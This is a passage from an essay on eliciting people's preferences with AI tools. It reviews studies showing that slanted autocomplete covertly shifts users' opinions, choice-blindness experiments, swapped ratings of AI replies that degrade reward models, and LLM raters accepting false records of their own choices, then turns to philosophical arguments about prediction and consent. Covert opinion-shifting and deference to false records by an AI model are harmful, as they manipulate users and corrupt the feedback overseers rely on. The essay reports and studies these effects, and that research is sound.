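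People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. These people were not a random sample. They probably disagreed with the suggestions more often than the others did, which should have made the shift harder to find.

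In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now used GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned left on some topics and right on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. People who used the assistant again shifted towards its position, while the views of those who wrote alone didn't change.

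The researchers told some people about the bias before the task and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped." They had expected a warning to work because similar ones have worked against misinformation.

About three-quarters of the people given the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. An earlier study of film reviews, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), helps explain why. Writers who agreed with the system's slant did not notice it. One reviewer who got mostly negative suggestions thought the system knew the film was bad. Another said the constant negative suggestions were convincing and that the review would have been more positive without them.

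Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had already found a shift in views among 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society, so the basic result has held up across several topics and models. It is less clear how much people's underlying views changed, or whether the change lasted. People answered the survey soon after writing their essays and may have wanted to be consistent with them, and the 2026 experiments did not follow anyone for weeks afterwards.

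### Assistants with no intended slant

The researchers chose which side the assistant would take. An ordinary email program presumably has no such instructions, but it still has to suggest one phrase rather than another, and Williams-Ceci points to other studies in which text from language models had a political slant. A weak, accidental slant would probably have a smaller effect than a deliberate one, but we can't tell from these experiments how much smaller.

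*Reactive Writers* (2026) studied how people write with an opinionated assistant. It suggests that even a neutral tool's suggestions may draw attention and tempt people to settle for a good-enough phrase, but that persuasion may depend on the assistant having an opinion. The study also found that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, which is limited reassurance because they could only judge the ideas the assistant showed them.

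Suppose Marta is filling in a letting agency's online form and types "I'm looking for somewhere". A model trained on her emails suggests "quiet, away from main roads", and she accepts it because she does like quiet. She also likes to hear some life outside, and would have accepted "central, with cafés nearby" just as readily. The agency now has a sentence she agrees with but might never have written herself.

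This assistant nudges each user towards whatever it predicts about them, rather than towards a political slant that someone gave it. If it nudges Marta towards quiet and the next tenant towards cafés, the changes could cancel out in a group average, as they could have in the GATE interviews. To detect these changes, the agency would have to show the model's second-best guess to some randomly chosen tenants and see whether they ended up wanting different flats.

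### Explaining a choice one did not make

Marta saw the suggestion before she accepted it, but in choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly change the record of a choice a person has already made.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, for some pairs, asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

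Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when everything they said afterwards is counted as well. Swaps between faces that looked quite different were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. Participants did better when they could look for as long as they liked, but they still caught only about a quarter of the swaps between dissimilar faces.

Participants also explained the choices they had not made, with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they explained their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the swapped face had. Others gave a reason that fit only the original, such as liking the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. So a few of the explanations kept some trace of the real choice.

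A preference between two strangers' faces has no consequences, and most people have no reason to remember it. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested the same idea on political views, which people care about more. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, they asked people in Malmö and Lund how they meant to vote. Participants then marked how far they agreed with 12 statements on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as whether petrol tax should go up.

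While 113 of the participants were filling in the form, the experimenter copied their style of marking to fill in a second sheet with answers that favoured the opposing coalition. The back of this sheet was sticky, and the experimenter pressed it over the real answers when taking the form back. Participants then had to explain some of "their" answers, add up the answers to see which coalition they favoured, and say again how they would vote.

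On average, people discussed four altered answers and corrected about one (22%). Those who made corrections said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the line, and only one person suspected a trick. People who described themselves as politically engaged or certain missed as many alterations as everyone else. In the end, 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp.

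Hall and colleagues report that 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment. Of the whole group, 10% switched sides, 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 6% went from undecided to having a preference, so roughly a third changed category. That is still a large shift for a conversation in which nobody argued with them. Voting intentions hardly changed in a comparison group whose forms were unaltered.

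The effect on votes may not hold in other countries. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration.

### Whether the change lasts

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the face experiment on a computer in Singapore and then had people rate each face separately. On the same day, people rated the faces they had originally chosen above the ones they had rejected by 0.38 standard deviations if the computer had swapped them, and by 0.91 if they had explained their choice without a swap. About two weeks later, 25 of the 32 participants rated the faces again, and the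 two gaps were almost equal, at 0.55 with a swap and 0.58 without. The swap seems to have changed their preferences only briefly, although a small lasting effect would be hard to detect in 25 people.

Changes to political attitudes may last longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers to a political survey. Some participants only had to acknowledge the altered answers, while others also had to argue for them. The shift in attitudes was still present a week later, and it was larger among those who had argued. In his thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) also concludes that giving reasons plays an important part in the change.

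Asking "why?" is one of the best ways for interviewers to find out what someone wants, and it usually does no harm when the person is explaining their own answer. But when the answer came from someone else and is wrong, asking "why?" may make the person more likely to accept it as their own.

### People who notice and say nothing

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants in choice blindness experiments notice that their choices have been swapped but don't mention it. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs and 23 choose between black-and-white faces, and swapped eight choices for each person. Afterwards, participants looked at all the pairs and pointed out the ones they thought had been swapped.

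Participants pointed out more than half of the swaps in both experiments, far more than in 2005. Of the swaps they had not pointed out, they later identified 83% of those with colour photographs (115 of 138) and 29% of those with faces (20 of 68). Their pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, including on trials when they said nothing, which suggests surprise.

Ten people in the photograph experiment never spoke up. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. Others assumed they had pressed the wrong key.

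Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed about 65% of the unreported swaps, but the results differed greatly between distinctive photographs and faces. Their objection is convincing for distinctive photographs. With faces, which most of the earlier experiments used, people could not identify most of the swaps they had let pass, and some of their correct answers may have been guesses. Petter Johansson also told the British Psychological Society in 2005 that interviews with his participants confirmed they had not simply been afraid to say something.

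When a person says nothing about an error in the record, the record stays wrong for anyone who relies on it, whether the person missed the error or politely ignored it. The difference matters to the person, though, because someone who noticed the error still knows what they wanted and can say so later if asked.

### Swapped ratings of AI replies

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the swap on the kind of rating companies use to train chatbots. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better reply in each pair. For some pairs, the next page showed the reply they had picked and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, it instead showed the rejected reply under a heading that said they had selected it.

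The 50 participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked a reply explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The 91% may overstate how often people missed the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written justification explicitly said that this was not the chosen reply, so people who noticed but didn't say so were counted as missing it. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, many of them only in a questionnaire at the end. Participants may also have had weak preferences to begin with, since their choices agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

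Wu found that many raters could not, or did not, stand by a choice a few seconds after making it, which is a reason to doubt how well each click reflects what they value. The result does not mean that 91% of the ratings in a company's files are wrong, because a company records the first click and nobody swaps it.

Wu then tested how unreliable ratings affect the reward model, the model that predicts raters' choices. Wu reversed a random share of the ratings in a public collection of 160,800 pairs of replies and trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data. With 10% of the ratings reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a company that checked accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

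Accuracy doesn't reflect the damage because it depends only on which reply scores higher. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to a firm reply about homework, which Ruth prefers, and 1 point to a gentle one. After training with some ratings reversed, it gives them 2.5 and 1.5. The firm reply still scores higher, so accuracy is unchanged, but the gap has halved from 2 points to 1. In Wu's experiment, reversing about 16% of the ratings halved the average gap for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger one.

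Reversing the ratings of close pairs did far more harm than reversing the same number of clear ones. Raters are also likely to be least sure about close pairs, so random reversals may understate the problem. In the most extreme test, with half of all ratings reversed, using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 replies worked no better than choosing at random, although the scores of the chosen replies kept going up. An accuracy check would have revealed that failure, because accuracy had dropped to 50%, but milder cases are easier to miss.

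Language models used in place of human raters have a different weakness. Wu told 15 models, most of them now old, that they had preferred the reply they had just rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu had the models state their choice without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false record 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. And when Wu reported a model's choice correctly but added that the other reply was much better, the typical model switched its choice in 91% of cases.

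### Inferring a view from one's own answers

One explanation for these results is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the theory, people often work out what they think by looking at what they have said and done, much as an observer would, especially when they have no strong feeling to go on. A man who realises that he has walked past the gym every day for a month may conclude that he doesn't much like exercise.

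A false record gives people false evidence about themselves. Suppose a Swedish voter agrees on a form that petrol tax should go up, and five minutes later sees the form marked "disagree". He has no reason to think anyone has changed it, so he looks for an explanation and remembers that his brother lives in the country and drives to work. That is a good reason to oppose the tax, and he could have given it before, but now it supports an answer he believes is his. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study that gave Americans false feedback about their survey answers, interprets its results this way.

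The autocomplete experiments fit self-perception theory less clearly. Williams-Ceci names self-perception as one of three possible explanations and says the experiments could not distinguish between them. Another is cognitive dissonance, in which people change their stated opinion because they are uncomfortable having written something different. The third is biased scanning, in which the suggested arguments are still fresh in people's minds when they answer the survey, without their having to infer anything about themselves.

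Biased scanning probably explains the results for people who accepted no suggestions better than self-perception does, since their essays contained none of the assistant's words for them to draw conclusions from. Self-perception better explains the results from the altered forms, where the only new thing was a mark on a line. But people who argue for that mark are also thinking of arguments for one side, so both explanations fit the larger effect that Strandberg and colleagues found among those who argued.

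### Asking a client to confirm an AI summary

Several of the interviews described earlier produce a text for someone to approve. Ruth edits her values card until she is satisfied with it. A legal aid chatbot could likewise show Denise its summary before sending it to the lawyer.

Suppose Denise types that she wants to fight the eviction because of how the landlord has treated her. The summary reads, "Client wishes to contest the eviction and remain in the flat." She never mentioned staying, but when the chatbot asks if the summary is correct, she clicks yes.

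Denise may really want to stay. Or she may have noticed the extra words and assumed they were legal phrasing, just as the participants who stayed silent assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. In that case the summary would be wrong, but Denise would still know she was thinking of moving closer to her sister.

She may also read the sentence, find it plausible and begin to think of herself as a tenant who wants to stay. When the lawyer asks why staying matters to her, she can easily find reasons, such as her neighbours or the cost of moving, and giving them may make her more sure. This is an inference from the experiments with faces, political forms and ratings, in which researchers falsified the record on purpose. An AI summary of someone's own interview may affect people differently.

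The closest comparison is an experiment on witnesses, *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017). The researchers showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping, had them mark their agreement with 20 statements about it, and secretly altered three of each person's answers. The researchers then discussed the answers with the participants, who corrected 61% of the altered answers and accepted 39%. When participants answered new questions about the film a few minutes later, their answers had moved in the false direction for 68% of the accepted alterations. By comparison, 19% of the unaltered answers changed between the two questionnaires.

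Some of the 68% had only gone from a definite answer to "don't know", and people may have accepted alterations mainly where their memory was already poor. Only 17% of the corrections returned to the person's original mark, while 64% ended up closer to the false answer than the original had been. The average distance was small, about 8 millimetres on a 96-millimetre line, but these results suggest that a client who edits a wrong summary may not fully return to what she first said.

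People are better at catching changes to facts about their own lives. Stille and colleagues describe another experiment in which participants accepted only about 10% of altered answers about rules they had broken in the past. Denise would probably notice if the summary said she owed four months' rent instead of two. Her goal is harder to check because she doesn't yet have a settled answer to compare the summary with.

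Naaman told Science News that he now turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. Similarly, before showing Denise anything, an intake chatbot could ask her to write one sentence about how she would like the case to end, then pass that sentence to the lawyer unchanged. If her words were vague, the lawyer would see that and could ask about them.

The office could also test how carefully clients read these summaries. With the clients' permission, it could put one false detail, such as the wrong date for a letter, into some summaries chosen at random, count how many clients corrected it, and fix the rest before a lawyer read them. Since people seem to catch factual errors more easily than misstatements of unsettled wishes, the result would probably overestimate how well clients check their goals. It would be safer not to plant a false goal, because a client might still adopt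 part of it after it was corrected.

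## When choices reveal more than words

Asking Denise to write down what she wants before she sees a summary assumes that she can put it into words. People can't always do this, even when they want something definite. In those cases, their choices may be a better guide than anything they would tell an interviewer. This is a serious argument for letting a machine predict preferences from behaviour.

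### Thirteen bets and a paragraph of instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two sources directly. In the study, 267 American adults made 13 choices, each between two bets, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar bets for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and they had a reason to write good instructions because their bonus might depend on one of the AI's choices. Afterward, they made 13 new choices themselves.

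Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices. It got 65% right with no information about the person, 71% with only the written instructions, and 74% with only the person's first 13 choices. Seeing two of the earlier choices was enough to match its accuracy with the instructions, but only if those choices were difficult, because most people make easy choices the same way.

Written instructions can work about as well as choices. Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions based on each person's 13 choices, and an agent that followed them got 73% right, about the same as with the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' averaged 239. But GPT-5.4, which Ellis and Huang used to check their results, wrote instructions that worked no better than the participants' own.

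Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the standard economic theory of risk, the preference should stay the same. Many people switch, and a description like "I like safe bets" omits the switch. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such inconsistencies for each person. For people with none, the choices and the instructions worked about equally well. With each additional inconsistency, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the instructions and 2.6 for the choices.

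Participants also decided whether an agent should act on their choices or on their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate option, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the one they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. However, the average difference was less than half a question out of 13, and the instructions did better for 28% of people.

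The test also favored past choices as a predictor, because the new bets were variations on the old ones and the correct answer was always another choice. Preference reversals suggest that choices would have been worse at predicting the prices people put on the same bets.

### Urgent emails and difficult ones

People can also be wrong about why they want something. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handle email at work compared pairs of invented messages and chose which one they would rather have AI help them answer. The messages varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Across 750 comparisons, people tended to want help with the messages that took more effort (a correlation of 0.60). Urgency had a correlation of about zero with their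 choices, yet when they ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first on average.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average, where 1 is most important. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave at the time and in 66% of their later reflections. But the reflections covered nearly three times as many themes, so urgency's share of all the themes rose only from about 20% to 24%.

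A rule that weighted the four factors by what participants said predicted 57.7% of their choices. A rule with equal weights predicted 58.9%, and one with weights based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. The rule based on what participants said gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%, which is too large a gap given that the two were nearly tied in the rankings. The behaviour-based weights came from the participants' own comparisons, which probably inflates that rule's accuracy.

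Urgency still doesn't seem to have predicted which emails people in general wanted help with, although they thought it mattered. A company that asked its users when to offer help would probably offer it at some of the wrong times. But urgency may have affected individuals in different ways. Some people may want help when they are in a hurry, while others may avoid it because they have no time to check a draft.

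### Strawberry jam and cat posters

In these two studies, a poor description led to a poor prediction. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found that explaining a preference can also change it, and not always for the better.

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the second group's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for the students who had given reasons for liking or disliking the jams. In a second study, of 243 students choosing courses, those who analysed their reasons also made choices that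 agreed less with expert opinion.

A student can disagree with a jam expert without being wrong, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, had people judge their own choices later. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of them captioned photographs of cats. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others answered questions about their studies and career plans. The experimenter then left the room while each student picked a poster to take home.

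Of the 21 students who had not given reasons, 20 took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. An experimenter phoned them an average of 25 days later to ask, among other things, whether they had hung the poster up, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a combined scale with an average of about zero, satisfaction was 0.26 among those who had not given reasons and −0.26 among those who had.

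Wilson and colleagues think it is easier to say what is good about a funny poster than about a Monet. The students listed about twice as many good points as bad ones for the humorous posters, but only slightly more good than bad for the paintings. They then rated the posters in line with the reasons they had just written. Once they had a poster on the wall and stopped thinking about reasons, their usual taste presumably returned. The effect on satisfaction was clearest among students who had taken few art courses.

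This explanation doesn't account for why students who gave reasons but still took a painting were also less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons (−0.10 against 0.23), since it gives them no cause for regret. The groups are small and self-selected, so the difference may mean little, but giving reasons may also have lowered satisfaction in some other way.

Most students in the jam study tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have partly forgotten how the first ones tasted. Five students who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed more with the experts, but five is too few to support a firm conclusion. The MIT Press Reader also suggests that students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected the experimenters to check. That is less likely in the poster study, because the experimenter threw the reasons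 away before the students rated the posters.

The jam, course and poster studies had similar results, but they come from overlapping teams. Other researchers have had trouble replicating the evidence for a related, stronger claim, that people make better complex decisions after being distracted than after conscious thought. An experiment with almost 400 people found no such advantage. That is a reason not to conclude that people choose better when they don't think, but it doesn't refute Wilson's results, which concern giving reasons.

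Wilson and colleagues did not draw that conclusion either. They cite other studies in which focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it did not disrupt people's attitudes in the same way. They also expect giving reasons to do little harm when the real reasons are easy to state, as they are for liking a can opener. An interviewer could ask Marta how she felt in each flat before asking her why.

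### How well people can report their own choices

People may know more about their own choices than Wilson's experiments suggest. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices, each between two rental homes. Each home had nine features, such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much each feature had counted in their choices, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

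The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without such people the three averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn money by describing them accurately, did worse than the participant. This suggests that participants had some direct knowledge of how they chose, beyond what they could infer from their choices.

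The format may partly explain the contrast with Ellis and Huang, since rating a list of features is easier than writing instructions in an empty box. But the people in the email study also ranked a list and still overrated urgency. They each made only 15 choices, too few to estimate reliably what any one of them cared about, whereas Morris and colleagues had 100 choices per person. The findings on emails, jam and posters don't show that people's accounts of what they want are generally worthless.

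### Choosing between two lives

A language model can also predict choices without any record of the person's own behaviour. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories. Each story described someone's work, family, friendships, income and death. The researchers varied details such as income and age at death, then asked which life the reader would prefer. Their analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to represent the US adult population. The results were unpublished when GPT-5.4 answered, so it could not have learned them in training.

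Two people who read the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person more often, about 66% of the time when it answered directly and about 68% when it reasoned first.

GPT-5.4 can do this without any information about the stranger. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, in an average pair, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other, and that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time. If 80% prefer the first life, the share who choose it is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%, so a model that always picks it will agree with 71% of people. Two people will agree only 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²), because either may be in the minority or answer as if at random. The real figure of 61% is a little higher because some pairs divide people less evenly than 80/20.

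GPT-5.4 seems to be good at identifying which option most people prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it was right for 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning first, with wide margins of error. Its direct answers implied trade-offs between income and a longer life, and between income and hardship at work, that were within 50% of the human ones. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices slightly better, but its trade-offs were less accurate.

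Researchers could use this to plan a survey, or to roughly estimate how a population values longer life against higher income. It is much less useful to a doctor with one patient. Even a model that always identified the majority's preference would be wrong about the 20% of people who truly prefer the other life, and nothing in its answer shows who they are. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as longevity, money and risk. Neither made a meaningful difference. The team says it cannot establish what specific individuals prefer.

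### A taste that exists and a goal that doesn't yet

These studies give good reason to use prediction when someone's taste is fairly stable but hard to describe. If Marta has always liked hearing some activity outside her window, the hotels and cafés she has chosen may reveal this before she can put it into words. An interviewer who insisted on a reason might get a worse answer, such as "somewhere quiet", because quiet is easy to ask for.

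They don't show that a record of choices contains goals the person hasn't formed yet. In the experiment with bets, people faced almost the same kind of decision a few minutes later, and nothing had happened in between to change what they wanted. In Denise's case, rent payments and internet searches might have shown that she was thinking of moving, but she decided to ask for eight weeks and an admission from the landlord only after the lawyer explained what she could bargain with.

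Choices can also conflict with what people want on reflection. Abdel Haq and colleagues mention people who don't wear a seatbelt although they think life is priceless, and people who care more about relationships than income but take the better-paid job. A model trained on this behaviour could predict it very well. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear in such cases, which makes an AI agent hard to evaluate. Choices between bets avoid this problem because few people feel guilty about which bet they chose.

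### Choosing first and reviewing the pattern

A method can use choices to find what people have trouble saying and still give them the last word. Lai and colleagues recommend showing users the preferences their behaviour reveals, so that users can see why a system acts as it does and better understand when they need help. The researchers did not test this, but their study and the others suggest how it might work.

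A letting agency could first show Marta a dozen pairs of flats and ask only which she would rather live in. It should choose difficult pairs, since picking a flat that is both cheaper and nicer reveals very little about her. Before showing her any results, it could ask her to rate how much each feature had mattered, as Morris and colleagues did. A model would then describe the pattern in her choices, much as Claude turned people's bets into instructions. The pattern might be that she chose the flat on the busier street in five of the six pairs where the quieter one had thin walls. The agency would show her those six pairs beside the description so she could check it.

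Marta might recognise the pattern and accept it. She might say it is a coincidence, because the flats on busy streets had sunnier photographs. Or she might agree that the pattern is accurate but still reject it. Suppose she had picked the flat nearest her office every time. Seeing this written down, she might realise that she doesn't want to spend the next five years living around her job. The agent would then be wrong to book the flat nearest her office, even if the model had correctly predicted that she would choose it next.

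Her rejection has to change what the system does, but it may not. Ellis and Huang gave models both a person's choices and that person's instructions. When the two favored different bets, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. If the agency left this to the model, how much Marta's objection counted would depend on which company's software it had bought. These conflicts came up in about a quarter of the questions, so an agent could ask only about those.

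Showing Marta a pattern also has the risks of a pre-filled answer. She may accept a false pattern and find good reasons for it, as people did with the wrong photographs. Seeing her own ratings and the six pairs should help. The agency could then give her a few new pairs without showing any predictions. If her corrected description predicts these choices better than the original pattern does, she has probably told the agency something it didn't know. If it does worse, she may have misjudged her own taste or named a goal that she isn't yet acting on, and the agent would have to ask her which.

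## If a prediction were always right, would asking still matter?

Every predictor described so far makes mistakes, which is a good reason to ask people what they want, but better models will weaken that reason. To see whether other reasons would remain, we can imagine a predictor that is always right. For any person and any decision, it predicts the answer the person would give after full reflection, with all the relevant facts, plenty of time and a patient interviewer who doesn't push.

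The machine needs a single answer to find, so assume for now that every good conversation would end in the same place.

The legal aid office in San Bernardino gets this machine. Denise's file arrives on Monday, and the machine predicts that after full reflection she would choose to negotiate for three things: eight more weeks in the flat, an end to the case, and an admission from the landlord that he ignored the leak. The lawyer skips the interview, negotiates in Denise's name and gets all three by Friday, but Denise still wants to fight when the lawyer phones with the news.

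She has got exactly what she would have chosen, but she hasn't chosen it.

### Finding out and making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran points out that "I don't know what I want" can mean two things. A person may have a definite desire she hasn't identified, which she or somebody else can discover. Or she may still be deciding, in which case she needs to make up her mind. Moran calls the first a theoretical question and the second a deliberative one.

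People usually answer a deliberative question by thinking about the world rather than themselves. Someone who wonders whether she believes a war is coming thinks about armies and governments. Similarly, Denise would decide whether she wants to stay by thinking about the ceiling, the school year and her sister.

Moran then imagines someone who knows all her own attitudes perfectly, but only by observation. A psychoanalyst tells a patient that she feels betrayed by a man. She doesn't doubt it, because the evidence is overwhelming. But she can't arrive at the feeling by thinking about what the man did. If she learned that he had done nothing wrong, she might reply that this didn't matter, since the evidence still showed she felt betrayed.

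Denise would be in a similar position if she simply believed the machine. She would know that an agreement suits her only because she had been told, as with her blood group. If the landlord then offered six weeks instead of eight, she might not see that this would mean moving before the end of term, and she would have to ask the machine again.

Moran, in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, notes that critics have asked what is wrong with viewing oneself as a spectator would. Often nothing is wrong with it. A gambler who has sworn off casinos would be wise to look at his record and leave his bank card at home. It becomes a problem if he treats his record as settling whether he will gamble tonight, because he has then stopped deciding.

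According to *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency*, Moran recognises that a person who could not speak for her own state of mind would have an ethically damaging defect. Skipping one interview would not leave Denise unable to do this. The argument is stronger against using the machine for everything, because she would then get little practice at making up her mind. It also makes people sound more reflective than most of us are about small choices, such as what to order for lunch.

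### Finding the word for it

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that putting a feeling into words can change the feeling. A good novel can show a reader an emotion she had not been aware of, and afterwards she may feel differently as well as describe herself better. Taylor therefore rejects the view that words only label feelings that were already there. He also holds that people can't make just any description of themselves true by adopting it, and that some descriptions are self-deceiving.

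Denise tells the lawyer that the landlord treated her badly. After talking about the notice on her door, she might say that he humiliated her. She can then see why a rent reduction wouldn't satisfy her and an admission might.

Moran accepts much of this but thinks Taylor's language obscures what causes the change. Coming to believe that one's anger is childish usually changes it, but calling it childish as an exercise does not. Moran also notices that a person who sincerely takes herself to be ambivalent is, at least to that extent, ambivalent, whereas taking herself to be wholehearted doesn't make her so. If he is right, an interviewer who leaves a client thinking she is torn has partly made it true.

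Taylor would also deny that the perfect machine is possible, because nobody can shut out every outside event that might affect a person, and interpretations of people can't be measured exactly. His main reason is that people change the concepts they use to understand themselves, so the words needed to describe their future may not exist yet. A medieval Catholic could not have predicted the Puritans in terms the Puritans would have accepted. This is a good argument against predicting people centuries ahead, but it is weak when applied to Denise's next five days, which probably require no new concepts.

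Taylor's point about words holds even if the machine is always right. The machine correctly describes Denise as she would be after the conversation, but the office is dealing with someone who hasn't had it.

### Porridge or prunes

The lawyer could tell Denise the prediction before doing anything. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay considered what happens then in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* He imagined an observer who knows everything about your brain and works out whether you will have porridge or prunes for breakfast. The observer may well be right if he keeps quiet, but telling you changes the brain state he based his calculation on. He can try to allow for that, but then he has to allow for the effect of the allowance, and so on without end. So telling you the prediction only gives you a fresh chance to choose. Hearing that you are about to sneeze, by contrast,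 doesn't give you a choice about it.

MacKay's endless regress is too strong as a general claim, because some people react to predictions in ways that an observer can allow for. There are four possibilities:

| Type of eater | Told "porridge", eats | Told "prunes", eats | Prediction that comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set on porridge | Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |
| Set on prunes | Prunes | Prunes | "Prunes" |
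| Goes along with predictions | Porridge | Prunes | Either |
| Defies predictions | Prunes | Porridge | Neither |

Only the defiant eater always proves the observer wrong. The compliant eater should worry anyone who shows people predictions, because whatever the observer announces comes true. We could then learn nothing from the observer's perfect record about what the eater wanted for breakfast.

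MacKay (1970) makes a further point in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* that doesn't depend on the regress. He defines "unconditional assent" as assent that people are committed to, whether they like it or not, once they accept the theory and the data. For example, anyone who accepts an astronomer's premises has to accept the date of the next eclipse. But a person who is still choosing is not committed in this way to a prediction of her own choice, even if the prediction turns out to be true.

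The office's machine is harder to defy than the breakfast observer. It predicts what Denise would say after reflecting in a way she hasn't yet, not what she will do on Friday, so she can't prove it wrong by doing the opposite. But even if she accepts the prediction as true, she still has to decide whether to act on it. She might ask why she would come to accept an agreement, and the lawyer would then have to hold the conversation the office had skipped. Or she might sign because the machine is always right, like the eater who goes along with whatever he hears.

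### A forecast of a signature

Denise has not yet agreed to anything. Taylor observes that some acts depend on rules. Raising a hand at the right moment in a meeting counts as voting, and writing one's name on a certain sheet of paper counts as signing a petition. If the chair of a tenants' association correctly predicts that all 30 members will vote yes and cancels the meeting, the members have not voted.

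The same is true of promises. Marta would promise to water her neighbour's plants if he asked. He knows this, goes on holiday without asking, and comes home to dead plants. He may be disappointed, but Marta hasn't broken a promise, because she never made one.

Consent gives someone permission they didn't have before. The lawyer can learn from the machine that Denise would give permission to settle, but only Denise can give it. She can also attach conditions or change her mind before she signs, but she can't withdraw a fact about what she would say after thinking it through fully.

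This matters most when the prediction conflicts with the person's actual answer. Denise refuses an agreement, but the machine predicts that she would accept it on reflection. If her lawyer could act on the prediction, her refusal would have no effect whenever the machine predicted a yes. In *McCoy v. Louisiana*, the Supreme Court protected a defendant's refusal even though his lawyer thought it unwise. When a patient is unconscious, a prediction may be the best available reason for treating or not treating, but it isn't the patient's consent.

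### If only the result counts

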